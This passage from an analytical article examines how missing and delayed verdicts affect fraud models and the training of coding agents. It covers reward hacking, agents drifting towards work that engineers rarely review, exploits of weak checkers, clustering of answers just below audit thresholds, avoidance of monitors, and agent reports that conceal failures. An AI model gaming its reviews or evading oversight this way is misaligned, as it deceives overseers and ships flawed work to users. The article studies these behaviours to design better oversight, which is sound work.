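Dhama also concludes that better reporting can help more than more complex models, because N enters the formula only through its logarithm. The conclusion may well be right, but it doesn't follow from this argument. Regret compares the learner with the best rule in the set, so a larger set raises the bound. The best rule in a larger set may also be better, but regret doesn't measure that benefit.

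### Why unequal observation is worse than its average

Suppose q, the chance that a task has a usable verdict by training time, is 0.9 for half of a company's tasks and 0.1 for the other half, an average of 0.5. If q were 0.5 for every task, each verdict would stand for 1/q = 2 tasks. With the unequal rates, 1/q is 1.1 for half of the tasks and 10 for the rest, an average of 5.6. If results are equally unpredictable in both halves, the company needs about 2.8 times as many tasks to get an estimate as precise as it would with equal rates.

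This is an example of Jensen's inequality. Going from 0.5 to 0.1 adds 8 to the weight, while going from 0.5 to 0.9 subtracts only 0.9. Dhama uses the inequality to argue that a network whose banks vary in how well they report is harder to learn from than one with the same average where all banks report equally well, especially if fraudsters concentrate on the banks that report poorly.

The effect is stronger when the same tasks do badly at several gates. Suppose half of the tasks have e = r = 0.9 and the other half have e = r = 0.1, with no delay. Then q is 0.81 or 0.01, and 1/q averages about 51. If each task instead has 0.9 at one gate and 0.1 at the other, q is 0.09 for every task and 1/q is about 11. In both cases, e and r each average 0.5. The first case yields verdicts on 41% of tasks, compared with 9% in the second, but its estimate has more than four times the variance.

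The main theorem multiplies the two averages. The product is 0.25 in both cases, but it doesn't accurately describe either one. A refined version uses the average of 1/q, but it counts delay twice because late labels both increase D and reduce q.

Reviewing some tasks more often than others can help if the extra reviews go to tasks whose results are hard to predict. A company needs fewer verdicts on work that nearly always succeeds.

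### A correction at every gate

The label-recovery paper offers a remedy, the *sequential triply robust estimator*. Where the doubly robust estimator corrects a single prediction once, the sequential version makes a new prediction after each gate and adds a weighted correction each time. For the coding company, each task contributes

p₀ + (A/e)(p₁ − p₀) + (AR/er)(p₂ − p₁) + (ARM/erm)(F − p₂)

Here p₀ is the predicted chance that a task has a flaw before anyone chooses tasks for review, p₁ is the prediction after the task is chosen, and p₂ is the prediction after an engineer reports a result. F is the verdict, coded as 1 for a flaw and 0 for no flaw, after the usual correction for known error rates.

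Suppose p₀ is 10% for a task. The company chooses it for review and runs an expensive automatic scan, which raises the prediction to 20%. An engineer then files a preliminary note, which raises it to 40%. If e is 0.5, r is 0.8, m is 0.5 and verdicts contain no errors, the task's contribution depends on which of these stages it reaches.

| How far the task gets | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Not chosen | 0.10 |
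| Chosen, but no result reported | 0.10 + 0.10/0.5 = 0.30 |
| Result reported, but verdict not yet in | 0.30 + 0.20/0.4 = 0.80 |
| Verdict in: flawed | 0.80 + 0.60/0.2 = 3.80 |
| Verdict in: sound | 0.80 − 0.40/0.2 = −1.20 |

Individual contributions can be far outside the range 0 to 1, but their average over many tasks is correct if one of two things is right at each gate.

| Gate | Either this probability is right | Or these predictions are right |
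|---|---|---|
| Chosen for review | e | p₀ and p₁ |
| Result reported | r | p₁ and p₂ |
| Verdict arrived | m | p₂ |

For example, the company may know e because it chose tasks by lottery, but have little idea which engineers forget their reviews. An ordinary doubly robust estimator multiplies e, r and m together, so a bad estimate of r makes the weight wrong, and p₀ then has to be right. The sequential estimator can still work with a wrong p₀ as long as p₁ and p₂ are right. If the company learns nothing new between the gates, the three predictions are the same, the middle terms vanish, and the sequential estimator reduces to the ordinary doubly robust one.

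Three requirements have no such fallback: every gate must have coverage, the error rates must be correct, and verdicts may be missing only for recorded reasons, an assumption Dhama calls *ignorability*.

The third term is also hard to compute in practice, because it requires R for tasks whose verdicts are still missing, and a verdict that hasn't arrived yet usually looks the same as one that nobody will ever report. The full estimator therefore works only if something like the preliminary note shows that a verdict is on its way.

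Dhama shows that the estimator's variance depends on the same four factors as the regret bound, with a leading term equal to the average of

p(1 − p) / (e × r × m × J²)

where p is the true chance of fraud. This formula understates the effect of errors when fraud is rare. If 1% of labelled payments are fraudulent and both error rates are 5%, about five in six fraud labels are false alarms. The variance of a corrected label is then 5.6 times what the formula gives. For an agent that makes flaws in 20% of its tasks, with engineers who pass 20% of bad work and fail 10% of good work, the true figure is only about 14% higher.

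### When people report only fraud

Ignorability at the reporting gate would require that, among approved payments with the same record, frauds and genuine payments are equally likely to be reported. In this pipeline, customers report fraud but don't call their bank to confirm genuine payments. Apart from mistakes and false disputes, every reported payment is therefore a fraud, so ignorability fails however detailed the record is.

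The opening illustration shows how badly this can go wrong. The network approved about 960,000 of the million payments, so e is 0.96. It eventually gets reports on 4,000 of those, so r is 0.42%, and 62.5% of the reports arrive in time. If the network ignores differences between payments and wrong labels, each of the 2,500 fraud labels counts as

1 / (0.96 × 0.0042 × 0.625) ≈ 400 payments

and the estimate comes to a million frauds, or every payment that month. This follows from the paper's own instructions, which estimate r as the share of approved payments that eventually get a fraud report. The predictions can't rescue the estimate, because the network trains them on labelled payments, which are all frauds. Dhama's sensitivity analysis doesn't help either. It measures departures from ignorability by how many times likelier a report is for a fraud than for a genuine payment, and that ratio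 is infinite if genuine payments never get one.

One repair is to define r as the chance that a *fraud* gets reported, which is two thirds here. Weighting the 2,500 labels inversely by r and by maturity then gives the correct total of 6,000 approved frauds. Another repair is to count silence as a "genuine" label after a deadline, as fraud teams do. The 2,000 unreported frauds then have wrong labels instead of missing ones, and ε₊ is at least one third. Both repairs depend on how many frauds go unreported, which can't be estimated from the reports alone, so someone has to check a sample of the unreported cases, as with hearts and copied answers.

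### How long to wait before training

Dhama also uses the estimator to work out how old payments should be before a network trains on them. If Δ is their age, the error is roughly

C / m(Δ) + νΔ

The first term falls as labels arrive, and C is larger when labels are scarce or unreliable. The second term rises because fraud changes at a rate ν, so old data is less relevant. If labels arrive at a steady rate λ, so that m(Δ) = 1 − exp(−λΔ), the best age is approximately

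(1/λ) × log(Cλ/ν)

For an ordinary card network, Dhama sets λ to 0.03 a day, C to about 0.031 and ν to 0.001 a day. At that λ, half of the labels arrive within 23 days. The formula gives a slightly negative age, which Dhama takes to mean that a network using the estimator can train almost immediately, while one without it should wait 77 to 120 days.

The best age can't be zero, because no labels have arrived by then, so m is 0 and the first term is infinite. The approximation works only if Cλ/ν is much larger than 1, and here it is 0.92. Solving the original equation exactly gives a best age of about 31 days. Correcting for missing labels may still let a network train earlier, but it doesn't remove the need to wait. A network could train on newer payments by using predictions learned from older ones, but those predictions could be wrong about new kinds of fraud.

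### Five ways a fraud gets its label

*Fraud Type Decomposition and the Observation-Mechanism Taxonomy* (Dhama, 2026) drops the assumption that all frauds pass through the same gates. It sorts about 30 types of fraud into five classes by how their labels arise. The rates below are illustrative.

| Class | Who produces the label | Chance of a label (q) | Weight, 1/(q × J²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen cards and accounts | The victim | 50% | 2.5 |
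| False disputes | The dishonest cardholder | 33% | 12.1 |
| Long build-up before the fraud | The lender, once the account defaults | 2% | 55.6 |
| Dishonest merchants | The merchant's bank | 7% | 22.3 |
| Scams | The victim, who approved the payment | 10% | 12.3 |

A merchant's bank earns fees from the merchant, so it has little reason to look for fraud. Scam victims pay from their own phones in their usual way, so the payment looks ordinary, and many victims are too ashamed to report the scam.

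**False disputes.** A cardholder buys something, keeps it, and tells the bank that someone else made the payment. Dhama models the probability of such a dispute as

σ((αa − c − βs) / T)

where a is the price, α the chance of a refund, c the cost of filing a dispute, β the chance of getting caught and s the penalty. T describes how far people depart from pure calculation. For a $200 purchase with an 85% chance of a refund, a filing cost of $5, a penalty of $2,000 and T = 50, cardholders dispute 6% of genuine payments if β is 15%, and 92% if β is 2%. With 2% of frauds also mislabelled, J falls from about 0.92 to 0.06, and the network needs roughly 270 times as many labels.

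Dhama presents these as two stable states of one system, arguing that when false disputes are common, they contaminate the bank's training data, so the bank catches fewer of them and more people file them. That could happen, but the model doesn't show it, because Dhama picks the two values of β instead of deriving them. In the model as defined, a bank that faces more false disputes has more reason to challenge them, which pushes the rate back down. The error rate still depends on people's incentives, so a rate measured in last year's audit may be wrong after the bank makes disputes easier to file.

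A criminal group invents a person and gets a credit card with a $2,000 limit. For six months the group makes a few small purchases a month and pays every bill, and the bank raises the limit to $15,000. In the seventh month, the group spends the full $15,000 within 72 hours and disappears. The bank writes off the debt 120 days later.

No label is missing during the first six months, because each purchase is paid for. Weighting cannot help, since q is exactly zero. Dhama proves that if fake accounts spend exactly like ordinary ones, nothing in a single account's history can distinguish them, which is close to restating the assumption. Dhama's more useful result is that if fake accounts opened in the same week, had similar limits and used the same shops, comparing them with one another would reveal the group, and more reliably the larger it is. But the calculation assumes that someone already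 has a candidate group to test, and finding one among millions of accounts is harder.

Dhama claims that estimating fraud from one pool of labels loses about 36% of statistical efficiency compared with estimating each class separately. Build-up frauds cause most of this loss, although they are only a twelfth of all frauds in the example. The calculation mistakenly uses an average weight of 9.4 instead of 13.4, and correcting this lowers the loss to 33%.

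A bigger problem is that, with these numbers, the paper's formula gives separate estimates a variance of 0.161, compared with 0.091 for the pooled estimate, so separate estimates would be *noisier*. Jensen's inequality supports this, because the average of 1/q is higher than 1 divided by the average of q. The paper also treats false disputes inconsistently, sometimes as frauds and sometimes as genuine payments with wrong labels.

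A stronger reason to estimate the classes separately is that a pooled estimate can get the total right and the mix of frauds wrong. In a million payments, the example's 12,000 frauds would produce 3,750 labels. Counting each label as 3.2 frauds gives the right total, but it implies 8,000 stolen-card frauds when there were 5,000, and 64 build-up frauds when there were 1,000. If build-up frauds doubled, the pooled estimate would rise by 64 instead of 1,000. Separate estimates may be noisy, but they would not systematically miss the change.

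### The same gates in an agent pipeline

In one month, the coding company's engineers reviewed 980 of 10,000 tasks, including 418 of the 1,400 flawed ones. Suppose they report results for 80% of the tasks they review, 60% of those results arrive before training, and they correctly fail 80% of the flawed tasks. Then about 160 flawed tasks, or 11% of the 1,400, reach training with the right verdict. Because of the missing and late results, each verdict on a routine task has to represent 104 tasks instead of 50.

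The same arithmetic applies to agents as to payments, as long as each probability is calculated over the tasks that passed the previous gate. The penalty for unequal observation also carries over, because it affects any estimate that weights verdicts by 1/q.

The sequential estimator could work better for agents than for payments. The company can set e itself by choosing tasks at random, and engineers report passes as well as failures, so ignorability at the reporting gate is at least possible. Dhama notes that a payment network can't check the estimator directly because it doesn't have the true labels. The coding company can review some of the work it skipped and compare the results. But bug reports are one-sided, like fraud reports, and the company has to re-estimate the probabilities and predictions as the agent changes.

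The regret bound is only suggestive for agents. If the company decides which tasks to review and the agent can't influence that choice, the objection that the learner sets its own e no longer applies. But the constant is still unknown and the proof incomplete.

The five classes are also only an analogy, but they help identify who would notice each kind of flaw, and when. A user who happily accepts bad work resembles a scam victim, since nothing looks wrong at the time. A flaw spread over several tasks is the closest match to a long build-up. Suppose an agent makes 20 code changes that each give a program one more permission for a sensible reason, but together let the program read every customer's data. An engineer could judge each change correctly on its own and still miss the problem. Longer waits and better weights would not reveal it, so someone has to review the changes together.

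## When the agent can influence its own review

What a coding agent writes during training affects whether an engineer reads it, how soon the verdict arrives and how strict the engineer is. The agent doesn't plan this, unlike criminals who build up a credit history before a fraud and choose purchases that produce no warning in time. But e(x), m(x, Δ) and ε₊ can all depend on x, which includes the agent's finished work, so an update that changes the work can also change the chance that someone catches its flaws.

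### Drift without intent

When unjudged work counts as a pass, training favours work that people rarely check. Suppose 30% of the changes in each of two coding styles have a flaw, but engineers judge 80% of the changes in the first style and 2% in the second. With rewards of 1 for a pass and −1 for a fail, the average rewards are 0.52 and 0.99. The agent only has to try both styles for training to favour the second, because an unjudged flaw earns the same reward as good work. This happens even if the agent doesn't know how reviews work or want to avoid them. A flaw also earns that reward if it surfaces after training or a lenient reviewer misses it.

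Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when such a drift accelerates. They consider a checker that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. As training raises the reward, q grows if

L + q × D² > 0

D measures how differently the network's weights would have to move to favour accepted errors rather than correct answers. L, the leakage, is positive if the weight changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. For fixed L and D, a larger q makes further growth more likely.

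In the simplest case, the model chooses among one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, with a separate parameter for each. Then L is −1 and D² is 2, so the error becomes more likely relative to the correct answer only if q is above one half. In a language model, different answers share the same weights, so L can be positive and errors can spread even when they start as a small share.

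Moya and colleagues also prove that a company can't detect the problem from the training record alone, because the answers, the checker's labels and the model's weights would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. The company needs some outside knowledge of which answers are right. It can, however, see from its own records whether the agent's work is moving towards styles that engineers rarely read. If it is, the company has good reason to review more of that work.

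### The deterrence condition

Let g be the extra average reward that a shortcut earns, compared with doing the task properly, as long as nobody catches it. Let F be the amount it loses if someone does, and d the detection rate, 1 − ε₊. The shortcut loses F only if someone reviews the work, the verdict arrives before training and the reviewer notices the problem. With e as the review probability, its average advantage over proper work is

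g − e × m × d × F

Training therefore discourages the shortcut only if

e × m × d × F > g

| Review probability (e) | Verdicts in by training (m) | Detection rate (d) | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 10g |
| 2% | 100% | 100% | 50g |
| 2% | 50% | 100% | 100g |
| 2% | 50% | 80% | 125g |

The factors of 50 and 100 are the weights that inverse-probability weighting would give these verdicts, because each caught shortcut has to represent all the similar ones that were not caught.

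The penalty also has to fall on the right behaviour. In the earlier example, a shortcut that always produced faulty code had a 2% chance of review and an average reward of 0.98. An honest attempt failed 30% of the time, had a 10% chance of review and averaged 0.97. The shortcut's g is 0.03, so a penalty above 1.5 for shortcuts alone would make the shortcut less rewarding than the honest attempt. If the company instead raises the penalty F for every failed review, the shortcut averages 1 − 0.02F and the honest attempt 1 − 0.03F, so a larger F widens the shortcut's lead. The company has to distinguish shortcuts from honest failures or review shortcuts and honest attempts equally often.

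The condition must also hold for every form the shortcut can take. If engineers read 10% of its uses on average but only 2% of those in a certain style, a penalty of 20g discourages the shortcut in general, but training still encourages it in that style.

### Why rare large penalties work badly

If a penalty occurs with probability q = e × m × d and has an average of c, its standard deviation is

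c × √(1/q − 1)

This is 2c when q is 20%, but 7c when q is 2%. For the average penalty to be twice its standard error, the agent would have to use the shortcut about 16 times in the first case and 196 times in the second. If a training batch contains 20 uses of the shortcut, the chance that none brings a penalty is 1% when q is 20%. When q is 2%, that chance is 67%, so about two batches in three would reinforce the shortcut. When a penalty arrives, it discourages everything the agent did in that attempt, including what it did well.

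Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested this by varying the probability of an audit and the size of the penalty together, keeping their product at 1. They trained a small Qwen model on the scores of a reward model that could not verify facts, and used the average of two larger reward models as a stand-in for true quality. In an audit, this average replaced the ordinary score, and the model also received a penalty if the ordinary score had been much too high.

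Two other language models then compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model. Without audits, the trained model won 66.6% of the comparisons. Auditing 2% of answers with a fine of 50 gave 67.2%, and auditing 20% with a fine of 5 gave 71.4%. The lowest advantage in training was −28.7 with the rare fines and −7.5 with the frequent ones, so a few fined answers dominated some updates.

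More frequent audits also put more accurate scores into the training data, which could explain the improvement without any deterrence. When Wang and colleagues audited 5% of answers and replaced the scores without a fine, the win rate was 68.0%. With the fine it was about 70.8%, so the fine seems to help too.

In GRPO, increasing a penalty eventually has no further effect, because the method divides by the spread of rewards within each group of attempts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that no advantage in a group of K attempts can fall below −(K − 1)/√K, which is about −2.5 for eight attempts. If one of the eight gets an enormous penalty, the other seven, including any uncaught shortcuts, each get an advantage of about +0.35.

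Suppose four of the eight attempts are shortcuts that pass and four are honest failures. Without review, each shortcut has an advantage of about 0.94. With a 2% chance of review, even an unlimited penalty would reduce the total push towards the shortcuts by only about 11%.

### Experiments with different review rates

Li and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on programming problems. A weak check accepted some wrong answers that a stronger check could expose. At the start of training, about 24% of the model's attempts already exploited the weak check. An attempt that passed earned a reward of 3.5, and an honest failure usually earned 0.5.

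The deterrence condition fits their results well. An uncaught exploit earns 3 more than an honest failure, and if a caught exploit earns −2.5, getting caught lowers the reward by 6. Random checks should therefore deter exploits only if they cover more than half of the passing attempts. The researchers checked a third, and exploits ended at 36% to 56% of attempts, compared with 53% without strong checks. In other runs, they checked every pass but gave caught exploits the same 0.5 as honest failures. The loss from getting caught then equals the gain from an uncaught exploit, and exploits ended at 1%, 8% and 21% in three runs. When they checked every pass and gave caught exploits −2.5, exploits disappeared.

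The researchers could also suppress exploits with fewer checks by starting with the problems on which the fewest attempts had passed, because an uncaught exploit had the largest advantage there. Checking a fifth of the passes in this order was enough. When they checked only a tenth, the exploit rate still ended at 40% and 45% in two runs. A much harsher reward of −11.5, also with a tenth checked, lowered the exploit rate to 2% for a while, but it rose again to 10% by the end of the run. When training continued, it reached 45% within ten steps.

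These two studies, both from October 2026, are among the few that vary the review rate and measure its effect on reward hacking. They used programs and other models as reviewers, so the verdicts were immediate, and both treated the stronger verdict as correct. No published experiment seems to measure how delaying verdicts affects reward hacking.

### Audits, fines and deferred pay

Economists have studied the same trade-off between the probability and size of a penalty since Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968. In Becker's model, people compare the gain from an offence with the expected fine. Doubling the fine while halving the number of inspections deters them just as well and costs less. This suggests that a company short of reviewers should raise the penalty.

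The argument assumes that people know the odds before they act. A driver may obey a speed limit because of a fine they have never had to pay, whereas a policy-gradient update can use only penalties that have occurred. There may be exceptions, as the late version of o3 in the earlier experiment did respond to what it believed the grader rewarded. But a company can't count on announcing a penalty to have the same effect as applying it.

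There is also a limit to what people can pay, so beyond some point a larger fine is no better a deterrent. In GRPO, the limit on advantages has much the same effect on agents, even though a reward can be any number.

Employers can hold back part of someone's pay until problems have had time to appear. Some banks delay part of a bonus for years and cancel it if the deals turn out badly. This gives the employee something to lose and the employer more time to find out what happened.

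Deferring the reward helps with an agent in training only because more verdicts arrive before the company trains on them. Suppose engineers review 2% of the work and half of the outstanding verdicts arrive every 12 weeks. If the company trains after four weeks, m is 0.21 and the penalty must exceed about 240g. If it waits 24 weeks, m is 0.75 and the penalty must exceed about 67g. The agent has no savings to protect, and the prospect of a later reward does not change its behaviour today unless training has already taught it to respond to that prospect. Deferral also leaves e and d unchanged, and by week 24 the verdicts are about an old version of the agent.

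A company could combine the two by giving a fifth of the reward after four weeks and the rest after 24. At week four the shortcut would then gain only 0.2g, so the penalty would have to exceed about 48g to discourage it at that point. The early reward would also be a weaker signal for good work.

The detection rate may also change in response to the agent's behavior. When penalties work, reviewers find fewer shortcuts and may check less carefully, which can allow the shortcuts to return. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) therefore rewards an AI agent and its AI auditor jointly, taking into account whether the auditor inspected the work and whether it caught an error. A company with human reviewers has the same reason to check that they are still paying attention.

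### Where verdicts are slow

An organised fraudster can look for payments on which labels are slow. Dhama tries to measure the damage by dividing payments into a group whose labels arrive quickly and one whose labels arrive slowly. If an adversary puts the cases that are hardest to classify into the slow group, the regret is supposed to satisfy

regret ≥ c × √[n × (KTₛ + Dₛ) × log N / (mₛ × eₛ × rₛ × Jₛ²)]

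Here s marks quantities for the slow group, and n is that group's size. The proof applies the earlier regret bound to the slow group alone. Dhama concludes that the result can be arbitrarily worse than the bound for average payments, and notes that fraudsters can exploit slow labels without access to the classifier.

The proposition has the same problems as Dhama's other bounds, but its practical point is sound. A good average is weak evidence of low losses if an opponent can choose where to attack.

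An agent is not an opponent, but training can produce a similar concentration. Suppose the review probability is 10%, the detection rate is 80% and the penalty is 25g. Half of the tasks get quick verdicts, with m = 0.9, and the other half get slow ones, with m = 0.2. The expected penalty is

- quick verdicts: 0.10 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 25g = 1.8g
- slow verdicts: 0.10 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 25g = 0.4g

Training discourages the shortcut on tasks with quick verdicts but encourages it on tasks with slow ones. The average penalty of 1.1g is above g, so a company that looked only at averages would think it was large enough.

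Training concentrates the shortcut in slow tasks only under conditions that a fraudster doesn't need. The agent must already use the shortcut occasionally on those tasks, or training has nothing to reinforce. It must also be able to behave differently on slow and fast tasks. Otherwise, training responds to the shortcut's average reward across both, which here would discourage it everywhere. The company usually assigns the tasks, so the agent can't seek out slow ones, but it may still be able to do a task in a way that takes longer to judge.

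The expected penalty also depends on what the company does with late verdicts. If it discards them, the penalty on slow tasks stays at 0.4g. If it uses each one when it arrives, the penalty eventually reaches 2g on both kinds of task, although the late updates are based on stale data. A fraudster could move on to another group of slow payments, whereas training would start to reverse the agent's habit. Dhama's proposition therefore helps identify where agent training could go wrong, but its worst case doesn't describe what an ordinary learner will do.

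There is limited evidence that models can adapt to the threshold of a review rule without planning to. In one test, Wang and colleagues audited an answer whenever one reward model scored it much higher than another did. They counted how many answers fell just below the threshold, a method economists use to detect tax avoidance. They found 3.7% more than a smooth curve predicted, compared with 0.1% more under random audits, which have no threshold. The difference could be due to chance, as its 95% interval ran from −0.2% to 7.6%. The model also didn't avoid audits overall, since the share of answers audited rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%.

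### Rewards that count when nobody sees them

A fine changes how much the agent loses when it is caught, whereas *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) changes what the agent is supposed to maximise. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task, with states, actions and rewards. In the monitored version, a second process, the *monitor*, determines whether the agent sees each reward. The monitor has its own state, such as whether a supervisor is present, and the agent's actions can affect it. Asking for feedback may carry a penalty.

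The agent's goal is to maximise the total of all rewards, seen or unseen, minus any monitoring costs. If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, the spill is just as bad as if the owner were watching.

Suppose an action has a true average reward of −0.4, and the robot can switch off monitoring without a penalty. If training counts only the rewards that the robot sees, switching off monitoring raises the total from −0.4 to 0. If training also counts unseen rewards, the total is −0.4 either way, so the robot gains nothing by avoiding the monitor. Counting only seen rewards also gives the robot a reason to seek monitoring when it does good work, because an action with a true average reward of 0.6 adds 0 to the total when monitoring is off.

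Parisi and colleagues considered describing the spill as a delayed reward instead, with the owner complaining about the wet floor later. But the complaint would depend on a spill that happened hours earlier, which the robot would have to keep track of. And if the floor dried before the owner came home, the owner wouldn't complain.

The definition doesn't supply the missing rewards, so the learner has to estimate them from those it has observed. Estimation is guaranteed to work only if the learner can observe every kind of reward under some conditions, which is the coverage requirement again. For the coding company, the doubly robust reward is a practical version of the same idea. If the review probabilities are correct and nonzero, its average equals the true value of the work, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding review.

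### A robot that waters plants

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) uses a simulated robot to compare ways of handling unseen rewards. The robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for watering a wet one. It also lost 0.2 at each step where it saw its reward.

A robot that used a reward model to fill in unseen rewards soon stopped asking for feedback and learned to water the plants almost perfectly. A second robot, which counted unseen rewards as zero, kept asking constantly because it got credit for watering a dry plant only if it accepted a penalty to see the reward. A third learned only from the rewards it saw, so it never learned what watering was worth without feedback and asked whenever it watered a plant. If an action had a negative reward, counting unseen rewards as zero would have made it worthwhile for the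 robot to avoid attention.

The researchers then limited feedback to the left half of the room. The robot with the reward model also watered the plants in the right half, although it had never observed a reward there. But when the researchers put cacti in the right half, where watering one reduced the reward by 1, the robot watered them about as often as the ordinary plants. Its behavior looked equally confident in both cases, though it was right only about the ordinary plants. A reward model trained on one kind of code could make the same mistake with another kind that nobody reviews.

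To make the robot more cautious, the researchers trained 500 reward models from different starting points. The robot repeatedly drew ten at random and improved its behaviour according to whichever predicted the lowest reward. In a room with unfamiliar plants, the ordinary robot had watered one kind most, and the cautious robot watered that kind only about a fifth as often. It still watered familiar plants, slightly more often than the ordinary robot did. The method depends on differences between the models' predictions, so it may not help if they all make the same error.

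### Rewards that can never be seen

Caution makes learning harder, because the agent also has to find out which rewards it can see. Many algorithms explore by assuming that an untried action is good until they see a low reward for it. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, show how this fails when the agent must press a button that carries a penalty to see its rewards. If it doesn't press the button, it never sees the rewards that would correct its optimistic estimates, and it keeps collecting a small nearby coin instead of a large distant one. Their algorithm separates exploring from earning by regularly sending the agent toward whatever it has tried least, even when the expected reward is low. In small grid worlds with five kinds of monitor, it was the only method tested that found the best policy in the great majority of runs.

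Some rewards remain hidden however much the agent explores. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* introduces an algorithm that assumes the worst possible value for any reward the agent has never seen. To keep this pessimism from stopping the agent from learning, the algorithm uses separate episodes to search for rewards that might be visible after all. In one test, it learned to avoid squares with a hidden penalty of 10, while an earlier algorithm kept visiting them. It outperformed the earlier algorithm in 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and matched it in the other five.

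The theory also shows that rarer feedback can slow learning, because the bound on learning time grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. When the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time, the algorithm still found the safest policy, but much more slowly. Giving the algorithm information in advance about how the monitor worked reduced the number of steps by about 30%.

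This pessimistic approach assigns the worst-case value only to kinds of work that nobody has ever judged, rather than treating every missing verdict as a failure. If engineers have judged some documentation changes, the company can use those verdicts to estimate the value of the others. The worst-case value removes the agent's incentive to move into kinds of work that nobody has judged, but it also makes the agent avoid good work that nobody can check.

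All these experiments used small simulated worlds, and the theory assumes a truthful monitor, which shows either the correct reward or nothing, whereas people can give wrong verdicts. If the agent can make faulty work look good, as with deceptive inflation, the reward model will learn the mistake and apply it to work that nobody has seen.

### Do real users prevent reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training Cursor's Composer on users' reactions gives the model more to exploit, because any part of the system that collects and scores feedback may have a weakness. But they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing else shows that anything is wrong. Real users want working code and are less forgiving. In their view, each attempted hack becomes a bug report that developers can use to improve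 the training.

Nearly every suggestion reaches a user who might object, so the chance of review can be far higher than an engineering team could achieve. Users also have different projects and habits, which makes it harder for a single trick to satisfy them all.

But the argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, and a reward based on quick reactions can capture only what users notice quickly. With the four-week half-life used earlier, only about 0.5% of flaws surface within Cursor's five-hour training cycle. Even if users reported every flaw as soon as it surfaced, the penalty would have to exceed about 190g. For a suggestion that fails immediately, m is close to 1, so a small penalty is enough.

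Users may also find it harder to notice problems as agents do more. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents produce actions and results faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that agents' reports can conceal failures. Longer tasks may help in one way, since Jackson and colleagues expect users to judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Users should then catch a larger share of the problems that are visible when they judge the result, but not of those that appear a month later.

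Cursor's two cases support both sides. The developers discovered the broken tool calls and the evasive questions, and they corrected the rewards. But they caught the evasive questions through their own monitoring, and the post doesn't mention complaints from users. Both habits also left clear traces in the company's records, which a flaw that looks like ordinary good code until it fails would not do.

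Real users probably protect well against failures that they notice during the session, but only weakly against failures that appear later. Cursor's published results don't include how often the code failed later, so they leave open how much those failures matter.

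## How to spend limited human review

The coding company has to rely on its own engineers to catch what users miss, and they can review only 1,000 of the month's 10,000 tasks. Those reviews can stop bad work before release, supply verdicts for training, and show how often the agent's work has flaws. One review can do all three, but the best tasks to review for one purpose are often poor choices for another.

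### What 1,000 reviews buy

In the month described earlier, 9,000 tasks look routine and 1,000 look risky. Of the routine-looking tasks, 10% have a flaw, and of the risky-looking ones, 50% do. The overall flaw rate is 14%, though the company doesn't know that. Suppose every review is prompt and correct.

| Where the reviews go | Flaws found | Estimated flaw rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 risky tasks | 500 | Anywhere from 5% to 95% |
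| 1,000 tasks drawn at random | 140 | 14%, give or take 2 points |
| 800 risky tasks, then 200 drawn at random from the other 9,200 | 422 | 14%, give or take 4 points |

The first plan catches the most flaws but provides no information about routine work. The margins in the other two rows are 95% intervals around the average result. In the third plan, the 800 risky tasks contain 400 flaws. The other 9,200 tasks contain 1,000, or 10.9%, so 200 random reviews find about 22 of them. Scaling up from that sample gives a standard error of

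9,200 × √(0.109 × 0.891 / 200) ≈ 200 flaws, or 2 percentage points

Reviewing a random task finds 0.11 flaws on average, while reviewing another risky task would find 0.5. Spending 200 reviews on random tasks instead of risky ones therefore misses 78 more flaws each month, but it narrows the range for the flaw rate from 90 points to about 8, or plus or minus 4. Another 200 random reviews would miss a further 75 flaws and reduce the margin only from 4 points to 3, so the early random reviews are much more valuable than later ones.

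Random checks look better here than they did in fraud detection, where only about 0.2% of payments were fraudulent and five random checks a day found almost nothing. But with only 200 checks a month, the difference between two months' estimates has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the estimated flaw rate would have to change by almost 6 points before the company could be fairly sure that the true rate had changed.

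### Audits that recover money and measure the tax gap

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has the same problem. It audits a random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to pay, and it chooses other audits for the money they are likely to recover. These other audits don't contribute to the estimate. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a single set of audits could do both jobs.

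A study done with the IRS treated the agency's random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a small population in which every result was known. Each year, an algorithm chose 600 returns from more than 10,000. It received the results a year late, so its choices for 2008 could use only the results from 2006. A random forest predicted how much extra tax an audit would find, using 500 pieces of information from each return.

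Their method, *adaptive bin sampling*, uses these predictions to set each return's chance of selection. It groups returns with similar predictions into bins, picks a bin with a probability that rises with its predicted amount, and then picks a return from that bin at random. One setting controls how strongly the method favours high predictions, and another gives every bin a minimum chance of selection. Because each return's chance of selection is known, the method can use inverse-probability weighting to estimate the average for all returns.

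| Method | Tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predictions and 10% random audits, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| The same audits, estimate from the random ones only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| Random audits only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

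The lottery found more than three times as much tax as random audits. It found less than auditing the highest predictions did, but that difference could be due to chance. The lottery's estimate had almost no bias, but its spread was 24.5%, so a single year's estimate could easily be wrong by a quarter. The model's estimate with 10% random audits was usually closer, with a typical error of about 10% from bias and spread combined.

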